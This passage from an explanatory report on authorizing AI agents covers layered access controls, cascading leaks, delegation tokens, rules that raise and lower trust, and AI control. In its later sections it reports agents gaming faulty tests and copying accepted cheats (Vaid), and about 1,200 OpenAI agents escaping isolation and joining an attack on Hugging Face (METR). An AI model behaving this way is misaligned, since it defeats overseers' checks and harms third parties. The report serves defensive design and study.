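The same tool can compare the rules for two workflows. If the manufacturer has separate rules for support by chat and by email, it can copy the email rules, change the task name to the one for chat, and use the solver to check whether the two sets are equivalent. If they give different results for any request, the difference needs a reason.

A lower refund limit for email than for chat could make sense, because chat customers have logged in, while the sender's address on an email is easy to fake. The limit should then depend on how the customer proved their identity rather than which channel they used. A customer who logs in and writes through the website would then get the same limit as one who uses the chat.

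Inconsistencies are harder to find when two tools do the same thing under different names. The order system might have an "issue refund" function with a limit of $50, while the accounting system has "issue credit note" with no limit. A support run that can call both can get around the refund limit by issuing a credit note. Comparing the two teams' rules won't reveal this unless somebody has recorded that both functions give money to a customer.

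Either a central team or the people who run each tool could write the rules. A central team can compare all the rules but may not know each tool as well as the people who run it, who may not see the rules for other tools.

### Microsoft's deployment

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, July 2026) describes how Microsoft divided this work, reporting on eight months of a system that controls what AI agents may do to the network equipment in hundreds of datacenters. The system covers more than 20 specialized agents, more than 30 tools, 123 human users and over 60 playbooks, which are fixed procedures that people wrote, reviewed and tested in advance.

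Each request has to pass five layers, and any of them can refuse it.

| Layer | Example |
|---|---|
| Platform | The requester has to belong to a particular security group |
| Tool | The agent may use the service that maps the network but not the one that reaches devices |
| Function | It may look up a device but not change its configuration |
| Parameter | It may not name an environment that begins with "prod" |
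| Circumstances | It may act only during an active incident and on at most 10 devices |

The parameter layer blocked the most requests. It matters even for read-only requests, because an agent that could look up any device could map the entire network.

Every request also carries what Malik and colleagues call a compound identity, which combines a token from the person who delegated the work, the agent's own identity and the circumstances of the task. As with the authority ceiling, the agent gets only the permissions that all three allow. However, the person needs an active session, which causes difficulties when an incident happens at night.

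The team that runs each tool writes the tool's rules in a human-readable file, and another person has to approve each change. Approved changes take effect within 30 seconds. The central platform team requires certain fields in every file, checks the file's format and sets limits that apply everywhere. A tool team can decide who may query its service, but it can't override those limits for any agent.

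After the tool teams took over in the fourth month, conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 to 1.4 a month, and the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8. New teams also joined three times as fast.

The faster changes are easy to believe, since teams no longer had to wait for a central group. The fall in conflicts is harder to interpret. Malik and colleagues all work at Microsoft and measured their own system, without a control group and with only three months of data from before the change. A new system may have most of its conflicts in the first few months anyway. Malik and colleagues also don't define a conflict. If they counted cases where two teams tried to edit the same central file, separate files would reduce the count even if the rules contradicted each other just as often. But the number of teams was growing faster, which would normally lead to more conflicts.

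They also report no unauthorized writes in eight months. The design made this almost certain for production systems, because it barred agents from writing to the core platform or to network devices. Agents could write only to less critical services, such as monitoring and development tools. The system blocked all 47 attempts it detected to gain extra privileges, but this count excludes any it missed. It wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, or roughly one a day at 450 operations a day.

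The approach relies on each tool team to write safe rules. One sample policy blocks environments whose names start with "prod-", so it would not block a new one called "production-east". Another sample lists the three datacenters a role may access, which is safer because it excludes new datacenters until someone adds them. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by having a solver check every proposed change against the central limits before the change takes effect. This would require a policy language like Cedar that a program can translate into logic.

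### When two safe workflows make an unsafe one

All the checks described so far examine one request at a time, so they can't detect a leak in which every request is permitted. Shared memory makes such leaks easy. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves the methods from one researcher's crystallography experiments, then reveals the unpublished work when a colleague asks what the group has been doing.

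At the manufacturer, a similar leak could take three steps:

1. A reconciliation run reads the confidential ledger, which shows that the company is short of cash and has postponed a payment to its castings supplier.
2. The company lets these runs save short notes for other staff, without amounts, and labels the notes internal. The run writes that the castings payment has moved to the 28th.
3. A customer asks support why an order of brackets is late. Support runs may read internal notes and answer customers, so the run explains that the castings haven't arrived because the company hasn't paid for them.

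The reconciliation run had no contact with outsiders, and the support run never opened the ledger. Each was reasonably safe by itself, but together they revealed the company's cash problems to a customer.

The model is also unlikely to prevent this by itself. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) found that models tend to treat a fact from anywhere in a workflow as available for every later step. In one healthcare case, a model copied clinical and payment details into an administrative handover that didn't need them.

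### The cascading problem

Military computer networks had the same weakness in the 1980s. *The Cascading Problem* (Millen, 1991) describes two connected computers, one approved to hold Top Secret and Secret data and the other approved to hold Secret and Confidential data. The connection carries only Secret data. Malicious software on the first computer could relabel a Top Secret document as Secret and send it across, and malicious software on the second could then release it as Confidential.

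| | Military network | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| First system | Top Secret to Secret | Reconciliation: confidential to internal |
| Connection | Secret data | Internal notes in shared memory |
| Second system | Secret to Confidential | Support: internal to public |
| Result | Top Secret data released as Confidential | Ledger information reaches a customer |

The Defense Department's risk index shows why two approved computers can form an unsafe network. The index is 2 for Top Secret to Secret, 1 for Secret to Confidential, and 3 for the whole drop from Top Secret to Confidential. Suppose each computer is just strong enough for its own range. Millen makes the cautious assumption that an attacker who defeats several computers faces only as much resistance as the strongest one offers. A path through the network is then a cascading path if

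max(resistance of each computer that lowers the label) < risk index of the whole drop.

Here the maximum is 2 and the risk index is 3, so the network has a cascading problem.

That assumption may be too cautious. Millen mentions an argument that two class B2 computers are together about as hard to defeat as one class B3 computer, if their flaws are independent. But independence is difficult to show, and two computers with the same operating system may share flaws. The manufacturer has even less reason to assume independence, because the same model runs both workflows.

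*The cascading problem for interconnected networks* (Millen and Schwartz, 1988) proves that, when the levels form a single scale, cascading cannot occur if any two computers' ranges either share no level or have one range entirely inside the other. Reconciliation and support fail this test because they share only the internal level. The company could pass it by keeping every note from reconciliation confidential. Support would then need someone in finance to write an explanation that customers may see.

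The test ignores which computers are connected, so it can raise false alarms. Millen also gives an exact method. It treats each level on each computer as a point and sets P(i, j) to the resistance of a direct step from point i to point j. Lowering a label costs the computer's resistance, while raising a label or sending data over a permitted connection costs nothing. If there is no direct step, P(i, j) is infinite. For each possible intermediate point k, the method then updates every pair:

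P(i, j) = min{P(i, j), max[P(i, k), P(k, j)]}.

This finds the least resistant path between every pair of points, and any path with less resistance than its risk index is a cascading path. With four workflows and three labels, the manufacturer would have at most 12 points and 1,728 updates, so a computer could repeat the analysis after every change. Deciding how much each workflow resists misuse would be harder.

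The company has to repeat the analysis for the whole collection. Suppose it connects a computer holding Top Secret and Secret data to a very strong one approved for Top Secret, Secret and Confidential data. This pair has no cascading problem, but the company can't safely treat it as one approved system when adding other computers. If a third computer with Secret and Confidential data joins, an attacker can lower a document from Top Secret to Secret on the first computer, pass it unchanged through the strong one, and lower it to Confidential on the third. The strong computer offers no protection because the label doesn't change there. Millen shows that a network can safely count as one system if every computer that handles several levels is strong enough for the network's full range.

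### Harmless facts that add up to a secret

In a cascade, one sensitive fact moves somewhere it shouldn't be. Harmless facts can also reveal a secret when combined. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) calls this compositional privacy leakage and tests it by splitting information between agents. One agent might have a list matching ID numbers to names, and another a list matching the same ID numbers to products. Someone who questions both can work out who bought what, although neither agent had that information. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) distinguishes this from inference, in which a single answer is enough to deduce the hidden fact.

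Ordinary labels don't solve this problem. If two facts are both public, the join of their labels is public too, so a system that tracks labels perfectly would still release the combination. The manufacturer would need a separate rule, such as one that makes a list confidential if it contains both customers' names and their products.

Surapani and colleagues identify limits on aggregation, meaning limits on what an agent can learn in total, as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorizing agents. The other is enforcement while agents are running. They compared ten families of security mechanisms with seven requirements, and limiting aggregation was the only requirement that no family fully met. Information-flow control and provenance records met it partially, and the other eight families did not meet it at all. Two of the reviewers based these ratings on the literature they had collected,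 so a working solution may exist elsewhere.

Database researchers have long known that a series of permitted queries can reveal a protected fact. Their defenses, such as auditing queries and adding random noise to the answers, assume a fixed dataset and statistical queries. An agent combines emails, calendars and tickets through ordinary language, so Surapani and colleagues don't expect those defenses to carry over directly. They suggest limiting the number of queries, restricting the purpose of each use, and requiring human approval for sensitive conclusions.

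For now, the manufacturer can probably protect only against combinations that it has thought of, and it can't expect to think of them all. It can list the few that would do the most damage, keep the relevant facts in separate memories, and require approval for any run that needs to combine them. Tomašev and colleagues add that an attacker can exploit this by dividing a harmful job into subtasks that look harmless, so that the purpose is clear only to whoever combines the results.

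### How authority shrinks at each hand-over

When an agent passes part of its task to another, Tomašev and colleagues want it to pass on only the permissions that the subtask needs. If A₀ is the authority of the person who starts the work and Rᵢ is the set of actions allowed by the restrictions added at hand-over i, the last agent in the chain has

Aₙ = A₀ ∩ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ.

This can't exceed A₀, however loose the restrictions are. Suppose a buyer at the manufacturer asks the model to check an invoice against its order and pay it if they match.

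| Holder | Restriction added | Authority that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | None | Read all purchasing records; pay invoices up to $5,000 |
| Orchestrating agent | This supplier only; today only | Read this supplier's records and pay its invoices up to $5,000, today |
| Lookup sub-agent | Order 4471 only; reading only | Read order 4471, today |

To enforce these limits, Tomašev and colleagues propose "delegation capability tokens", which build on an earlier design called macaroons. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a restriction but not remove one. The service creates the first signature with a secret key. Whoever adds a restriction feeds it and the current signature into a one-way function, then passes on the new signature but not the old one. The service can repeat the calculation from its key to check the token. The sub-agent can't work backwards to the earlier signature, so it can't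 remove the restriction.

An agent may also have a permission it shouldn't be able to pass on. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "meta-permissions", which control what each agent may delegate, because an agent that is competent at a task may be a poor judge of whether another agent is. An outside verifier might need to approve the transfer. If an agent starts to behave suspiciously, the system should cancel credentials along the entire chain, including those the agent has already passed to others.

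In a long chain, the person at the start can't realistically check what the fifth agent does. Tomašev and colleagues propose fixed points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the person for fresh authority. All of this is a design proposal, and they report no experiments with it.

Common platforms don't yet narrow authority in this way. Surapani and colleagues rated two typical setups and found no mechanism for it in either. One was Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where one agent calls another with the permissions its role already has. The other used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Hand-overs between organizations are harder still, because the receiving system may not be able to interpret the restrictions well enough to confirm that they are narrower than before.

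A sub-agent can gain authority it wasn't meant to have even when every token is correct. If it receives tokens from two people, it has the permissions of both, which can be more than either person had. For example, if one person is allowed to read payroll and the other to write to outsiders, the sub-agent can do both. Separate runs for each person prevent this, as they do for other shared agents. A restricted sub-agent may also get the orchestrator to do something it can't do itself. In the invoice example, the lookup sub-agent can't pay, but it can falsely report that the order matches, and the orchestrator may then make the payment. Tokens only limit what an agent can do directly, so the company still has to check what the orchestrator does with the sub-agent's answer.

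A hand-over sometimes has to add authority. Microsoft's agents, for example, can't change production systems, but they can pass a repair to a playbook that can. The same arrangement went wrong in Hardy's story of the compiler and the billing file. It is much safer here because people have set the playbook's steps in advance, although an agent that chooses the wrong playbook or the wrong device could still cause an outage. Malik and colleagues require a person's approval for the riskiest production changes, and agents can't start that approval process. They acknowledge that their rules, which apply to each agent separately, don't fully solve the problem of one agent acting on another's output.

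## Raising and lowering trust over time

A workflow's starting trust level is based on tests the company ran before the workflow went live, and those tests go out of date. Real work soon produces more evidence than any pilot. The work can also change, as it did when the manufacturer acquired a German subsidiary, and so can the system, sometimes without a change to the model.

In spring 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse for some users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three product changes and reports that they did not affect the API, through which other companies use the models. According to LeadDev, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on March 4, introduced a bug on March 26 that made the agent discard its earlier reasoning, and limited the agent's text between tool calls to 25 words on April 16. InfoQ (2026)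 reports that Anthropic's internal checks missed all three problems, partly because staff used different versions and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. If a company had tested Claude Code in February, its results would not have reflected these changes.

### Rising slowly and falling fast

Factories have long adjusted how closely they check a supplier. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* summarizes an international standard for inspecting goods in batches. A supplier moves from tightened to normal inspection after five accepted batches in a row, and moves back after two rejections within five batches. A supplier on reduced inspection loses that status after one rejection. According to ISO (1999), these rules are meant to protect the buyer if quality deteriorates and to offer a chance of lower inspection costs.

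This asymmetry exists partly because a failure is much more informative than a success when failures are rare. Suppose the manufacturer's model fails either 0.3% or 3% of the time. One failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 10. One success multiplies them by 0.97/0.997, or about 0.973, so it takes 84 successes to cancel one failure.

Trusting an AI system too much usually does more harm than trusting it too little. In reconciliation, an unnecessary review costs $2, while a wrong correction costs $2,000. But withdrawing authority can also do harm. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair a Microsoft cloud network. If they fail too often at one category of incident, they drop to a lower level of authority for that category only. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can fall back to only giving advice. The agents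 resolve common incidents in minutes, where people took hours, so falling back during a large outage could prolong it.

Several designs let software lower a trust level but require a person to raise it. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), each skill has its own level, and no language model can edit the file that records it. In *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), a promotion also requires that reviewers are correcting only a small share of the agent's outputs, and a smaller share than three evaluation periods earlier. If reviewers never find anything to correct, that share can't fall, so the skill can never be promoted.

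### How TRAP sets a level

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, specify a rule precisely enough to simulate. Their Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP) takes three scores between 0 and 1 at regular intervals and combines them:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk.

Readiness corresponds to one of six levels, from 0 to 5, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. The agent starts at the level that matches its readiness. At each later interval, TRAP does one of three things:

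- **Cut:** If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, the agent drops immediately to the level that matches its new readiness, unless it is already there or lower.
- **Raise:** Otherwise, if readiness is at least 0.05 above the upper boundary of the agent's current level, the interval counts toward a promotion. Three such intervals in a row raise the agent by one level.
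- **Hold:** Otherwise, the level stays the same and the count returns to zero.

Shihab and colleagues did not calibrate the weights or boundaries, with some strange results. Readiness can't exceed 0.80, but rising to level 5 requires 0.85, so no agent can earn the top level. An agent with perfect trust and stability but the maximum risk has a readiness of 0.60, which is enough for level 3.

Suppose the manufacturer's support agent has a trust score of 0.70, stability of 0.75 and risk of 0.20. Its readiness is 0.535, which corresponds to level 3. A faulty update then lowers trust to 0.40 and stability to 0.55 and raises risk to 0.70, which reduces readiness to 0.225, or level 1. If this 0.31 drop happens in one interval, TRAP cuts the agent to level 1 immediately.

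If the same decline happens in five equal steps, each drop is only 0.062 and TRAP never reacts. The table compares TRAP with a symmetric rule, which lowers the level by one after readiness has been more than 0.05 below the current level's lower boundary for three intervals in a row.

| Interval | Readiness | Matching level | TRAP | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.535 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
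| 1 | 0.473 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.411 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.349 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.287 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If readiness then stays at 0.225, the symmetric rule reaches level 1 at interval 7. TRAP leaves the agent at level 3 indefinitely.

### Sudden and gradual decline in simulation

Shihab and colleagues compared five policies on the same 100 synthetic traces of trust, stability and risk scores. Each trace had 100 intervals, with trouble starting at interval 40 and recovery at interval 60. The policies were TRAP, the symmetric rule, a static policy that never changes the level, a version of TRAP that uses only the trust score, and another that uses only the risk score.

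When the trouble came suddenly, TRAP cut authority in the same interval on every trace, while the symmetric rule took two intervals longer. TRAP also raised authority sooner afterwards, after an average of 10.7 intervals instead of 17.1. However, this measures only the time to the first increase, and TRAP sometimes cuts further than the symmetric rule, leaving the agent at a lower level, where it needs less readiness to move up. TRAP also granted 55.5% of its increases while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% for the symmetric rule.

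The researchers then spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. They counted how many of the 20 intervals before recovery an agent spent at a higher level than its readiness supported.

| Policy | Sudden decline | Over 5 intervals | Over 10 intervals | Over 20 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 19.9 | 19.1 | 17.9 | 15.4 |
| Symmetric | 9.8 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| TRAP | 0.8 | 18.9 | 18.2 | 15.9 |

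When the decline was gradual, TRAP did about as badly as the static policy. It lowered authority on only 4 of the 100 traces when the decline took 5 intervals, and on none when it took longer. Its figures improve with slower declines only because readiness then takes longer to fall below the level the agent already holds. The trust-only and risk-only policies are hard to compare on this measure because they set levels from scores that are usually higher than readiness.

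These results show how the rule behaves, but not how much damage it would prevent, because the simulation had no AI agent and its levels carried no actual permissions. Still, slow declines are a realistic concern. Anthropic's tests missed a quality drop of about 3%, and a series of drops that size could do considerable damage without a single sharp fall.

Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a fallback that responds to low readiness even when the decline was slow. Another option is to measure the drop from the readiness at which TRAP last set the level. In the worked example, that drop reaches 0.124 at interval 2, so the agent would fall to level 2 then and to level 1 at interval 4. Both ideas still need testing.

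### Two agents in the same condition

In the worked example, the agent ends at level 1 or level 3 with exactly the same scores, depending on how fast they fell. Shihab and colleagues measure this with a path-dependence index. For a given set of current scores,

index = highest possible level − lowest possible level,

where both levels range over every history that could lead to those scores. An index of 0 means that only the present matters.

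The index was at least 3 in each of the 50 conditions examined, which had readiness between 0.484 and 0.548. For example, with trust at 0.68, stability at 0.76 and risk at 0.16, readiness is 0.536, and an agent could be at level 0 or level 3. The true index could be higher, because the method failed to construct histories that ended at level 4.

The gap between those two agents would shrink if their scores held steady. At a readiness of 0.536, TRAP would raise the agent at level 0 to level 2 within six intervals. That agent would remain one level behind, because level 3 requires a readiness of 0.55. At a readiness of 0.225, the gap between levels 1 and 3 would not shrink.

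That second gap is unsafe because the agent at level 3 has authority that its current scores don't support. Other differences are justified. If an agent paid a fraudulent invoice last week and nobody has found out why, there is reason to trust it less than an agent with the same scores and no such failure, even if its scores have recovered. Taking some history into account also prevents an agent whose readiness hovers around a boundary from gaining and losing permissions at every interval.

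A difference in authority between two agents can also be unfair to the people they serve. Imagine that a fault in the order database leads the manufacturer to cut the email support agent's authority, while the chat agent keeps its own because it was offline that night. Engineers fix the fault and both agents have the same scores, but email customers still wait for a clerk to approve refunds that chat customers get immediately. Because the cause is gone, the email agent's history no longer predicts more failures, so the manufacturer should restore its level without making it earn promotion again. To do that, the manufacturer needs to record the reason for each cut, which TRAP doesn't use.

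### Evidence that no longer applies

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, makes those reasons explicit. Under this approach, evidence can support authority only if

it is valid now **and** it applies to current conditions.

The manufacturer's 300 clean tests on domestic invoices are still valid but don't apply to the German subsidiary's invoices. The system identifies which claims about the agent are supported by the evidence that still applies, and the company's policy sets how much authority the agent gets based on those claims, up to a fixed limit.

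Whenever the agent's authority is raised or lowered, the system increases a version number by one. It labels each action it approves with the current version number. Suppose the system approves a stock order under version 41 and puts it in a queue. Before the order goes out, the agent's trading limit is lowered because of new evidence, and the version becomes 42. The software that submits orders then rejects the order because its version number is out of date. The agent can request the order again, but the system must make a complete new decision under version 42.

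A single version number covers all of an agent's authority, so changing its refund limit would also invalidate queued approvals for unrelated actions. The version check also can't recall an order that has already reached the broker. To stop that order, the broker's own system would have to compare version numbers as it carries out the order.

Shajari tested a prototype in one domain, using an open-source trading program and a simulated broker. In the main scenario, the market changed while the model, its instructions and its tools stayed the same.

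| Market | Version | Largest order | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | $10,000 | Trade live without approval |
| Unfamiliar | 2 | $1,000 | Propose simulated trades for a person to approve |
| Familiar again | 3 | Restored | Restored |

In other scenarios, replacing the model reduced the agent's authority, while changing the dashboard's color theme had no effect. When Shajari presented an approval from version 1 after the change to version 2, the gateway rejected it before anything reached the broker. Given the same evidence, a policy with a higher tolerance for risk still allowed live orders of up to $5,000, so the level of authority depends on the policy as well as the evidence.

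These tests show that the prototype follows its rules. Shajari told the program that the market had changed, so the tests did not measure how well it would notice a change by itself. They also did not assess whether $1,000 was a sensible limit, and they did not include an actual queue or an outside broker.

The agent in this scenario regained its authority as soon as the market returned to normal. This was reasonable because nothing had cast doubt on the agent itself, and its earlier test results applied again. Raising trust slowly makes more sense after an agent has failed for unknown reasons.

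Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, consider which changes should suspend an agent's authority altogether. Each grant comes with a list of changes that it can survive and a ceiling that stays fixed. If a change isn't on the list, the grant stops until someone issues a new one, even if the agent only wants to do things that were allowed before. While the grant lasts,

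active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling.

The system can lower active authority freely but needs evidence to raise it. No amount of evidence can raise the ceiling, because the agent often produces that evidence itself, for instance by running its own tests. The manufacturer could class routine price-list updates as harmless changes but leave out new model versions, so that each new version has to pass the starting tests again.

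### Reviewing old permissions

The original list of permissions may also have been wrong. Cloudflare's Grant Review Loop uses activity logs to look for permissions that a type of task has but doesn't need, or needs but doesn't have. If many successful runs haven't used a permission, the system proposes removing it. If tasks tend to fail when the same action is refused, it can propose adding the permission, provided the task's definition and the resource's owner support this. A person decides whether to accept a proposal, and any change applies only to future tasks.

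An unused permission may still be necessary. Suppose the nightly reconciliation needs its permission to open support cases with the payment processor one night a year, on average. It has a 78% chance of going 90 nights without using that permission, so a quarterly review would probably recommend removing it.

Repeated refusals are even weaker evidence that a workflow needs more permissions, because a run can attempt actions the work doesn't require. An attacker who puts the same hidden instruction in 40 invoices can cause 40 refusals. The instruction may also distract the model from its real task, so the refusals would coincide with failed work. If the system added permissions in response to refusals, the attacker could gain access by repeating the attack. The task's definition is a better guide to which permissions are needed. For example, reconciling a ledger does not require sending it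 to an unknown recipient.

### How users of Claude Code changed their oversight

Many people raise an agent's trust level without a formal rule. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

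Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean more careful oversight. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. Claude Code also required manual approval by default, so some users may just have been changing a setting they disliked. And people who reached 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with autonomy from the start. The figures don't show whether the agent had earned the extra freedom in each user's work.

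Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, starting August 14, 2026. In this mode, a classifier checks actions and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

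In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress. This reduces the agent's authority, but the study suggests that manual approval could be a weaker check than the classifier. However, a user who has just seen several blocked actions might pay closer attention than the testers did.

The same study suggests that a company shouldn't raise a trust level just because reviewers rarely object. Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate may mean that the agent is competent or that its reviewers have stopped checking carefully. If the manufacturer's model made mistakes in 2% of its outputs and reviewers caught 13.6% of them, they would correct only 0.27% of outputs, and the model's error rate would appear to be about a seventh of what it was.

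Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting known errors to test the reviewers. The company can then estimate the model's true error rate:

true error rate ≈ correction rate ÷ share of planted errors caught.

This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

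## What changes if the model itself may be untrustworthy

Planted errors show how well reviewers catch ordinary mistakes, but they are a poor guide to how well those reviewers would catch bad work that a model was trying to get past them.

An organization may distrust a model because it makes mistakes, because outsiders can manipulate it, or because it may pursue aims of its own. A model could pursue its own aims without malice or consciousness if, for example, training left it so strongly disposed to earn passing scores that it broke its operator's rules to get them. Any of these problems could produce the same false ledger entry, but a clean test record is stronger evidence against some of them than others.

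| Cause | How the manufacturer's ledger goes wrong | What a clean test record is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The model misreads a German invoice | A lot, if the tests resemble the real work |
| Manipulation | The model follows an instruction hidden in an invoice | Less, because attackers choose their inputs |
| Aims of its own | The model enters a false correction because it serves some aim | Less, because the model may act differently when it recognizes a test |

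Research on AI control starts from the premise that safety should hold even if the model does not cooperate. Calling a model untrusted in this sense means that safety must not depend on its good behavior, even if no one has shown it to be hostile.

### A limit above every workflow

Control research judges the model as a whole, asking how much harm these weights could do and how good the evidence is that they won't. Access policy judges the context, such as the task, the data and the counterparty. A company needs both judgments, so the authority ceiling gets one more term:

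ceiling = model-wide limit ∩ task ∩ person ∩ service

The model-wide limit applies in every workflow, and no workflow's owner can loosen it. At the manufacturer, it could bar the model from changing access policies, data labels, activity logs or the software that enforces refund caps. Otherwise, the code workflow's team might give the model access to that software without realizing that the support workflow relies on it. The limit could also cap the total that all workflows pay out in a day and include a switch that pauses every run.

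Limits enforced by software outside the model hold regardless of the model's motives. A $50 refund cap blocks a $60 refund whether the model misread the order, obeyed a customer or acted for reasons of its own. The proof behind Conflux also allows for a model that behaves arbitrarily.

The expected-loss rule is harder to apply to a model that may be working against the company, because nobody has a good estimate of its chance of failure, p. A cautious substitute is to assume that every run does the worst thing its authority allows. In the support workflow, the $200 daily limit on refunds already caps that loss.

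| Workflow | Worst use of granted authority | Limit on the financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Wrongful refunds every day | $6,000 a month |
| Price negotiation | Paying the top price on every contract | The gap between the top price and a good price |
| Ledger reconciliation | Proposing false corrections | Whatever the clerk misses and the company can't reverse |
| Code changes | Proposing a fix with a hidden flaw | No fixed amount |

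### Bad work within granted authority

Suppose a developer asks the model to fix an error in how the billing software rounds sales tax. The model reads the code, corrects the rounding on a separate branch, runs the tests and proposes the change, which also contains a subtle flaw unrelated to rounding.

The access policy doesn't stop this, because the run has the right task, takes a permitted action, and works on the right repository. Labels don't help either, because the flaw needn't come from untrusted text. Taking away more permissions would only prevent the run from doing its job, since it has to write billing code to fix it.

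The company therefore has to judge the work directly. A developer should read the change without relying on the model's explanation of it, and some of the tests should be ones the model neither wrote nor saw. The company can also let only people change the code that moves money, which reduces the damage a missed flaw could do. Even so, a reviewer who catches 90% of ordinary mistakes may catch a much smaller share of the flaws that a capable model has tried to hide.

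A second run of the same model is a weak reviewer when the model itself may be untrustworthy. It may catch careless mistakes, but any aim that the weights produce in the first run could also appear in the second. A checker with different weights, such as Noyan's small permission classifier, is more independent than the agent's own model.

### Why four workflows can fail together

Suppose each of the manufacturer's four workflows has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four happen in the same month is

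0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000001,

or one in 100 million. But all four workflows use the same weights. If there is a 0.5% chance each month that some shared cause makes them all fail, such as a bad model update, then the chance of a joint failure is at least one in 200. That is 500,000 times higher, even though each workflow still fails 1% of the time.

Four teams that each test their own workflow would not notice the difference, because each would measure 1% either way. The company wouldn't soon learn it from experience either, since a joint failure with these odds happens about once in 17 years. It therefore makes sense to add up the worst losses across workflows and check that the company could survive all of them at once.

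The shared cause also makes a failure in one workflow evidence of failure in the others. It accounts for half of each workflow's 1%, so when reconciliation fails, there is a 50% chance that the shared cause is responsible. The chance that support fails in the same month then rises from 1% to about 50%, whereas it would stay at 1% if the workflows were independent.

### Evidence that runs influence one another

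Communication between agents can link their failures, as can shared weights. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, examines a July 2026 incident at OpenAI that occurred while agents were taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

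Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given unsolvable tasks by mistake. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scoring worked. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Agents joined the attack while recognizing that it was outside their assigned task, so their behavior is hard to describe as a mistake or as manipulation by an outsider.

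The agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and they ran on more than one model. So a company can't assume that different models will fail independently, or that separate runs are isolated because each has its own task. METR's account is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, lacked data on a small share of the relevant activity, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

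An experiment gives clearer evidence of cause and effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy that test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

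Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated when it contained a cheat that the automated check had accepted. The weights were the same throughout, so isolated tests could greatly underestimate how often a model fails in a team.

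When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as a sign of permission, and that they can still learn the method from a rejected one. This is a reason for the manufacturer to keep rejected code out of what later runs read, although Vaid didn't test whether that works.

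Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors. On one programming problem, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

Agents carried the habit of cheating over to new work mainly within the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, 39% cheated, compared with 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This supports starting a new run for each task.

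Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. By the rule of three, its true rate of cheating could still be up to 3.6%, and possibly higher because the 84 cases were repeated attempts at a smaller set of problems. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most experiments began with a cheat that Vaid had planted, so the rates don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work.

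### When one incident should lower trust everywhere

After a serious incident, the manufacturer has to decide whether to restrict one workflow or all of them. The answer depends on which other workflows the same cause could affect.

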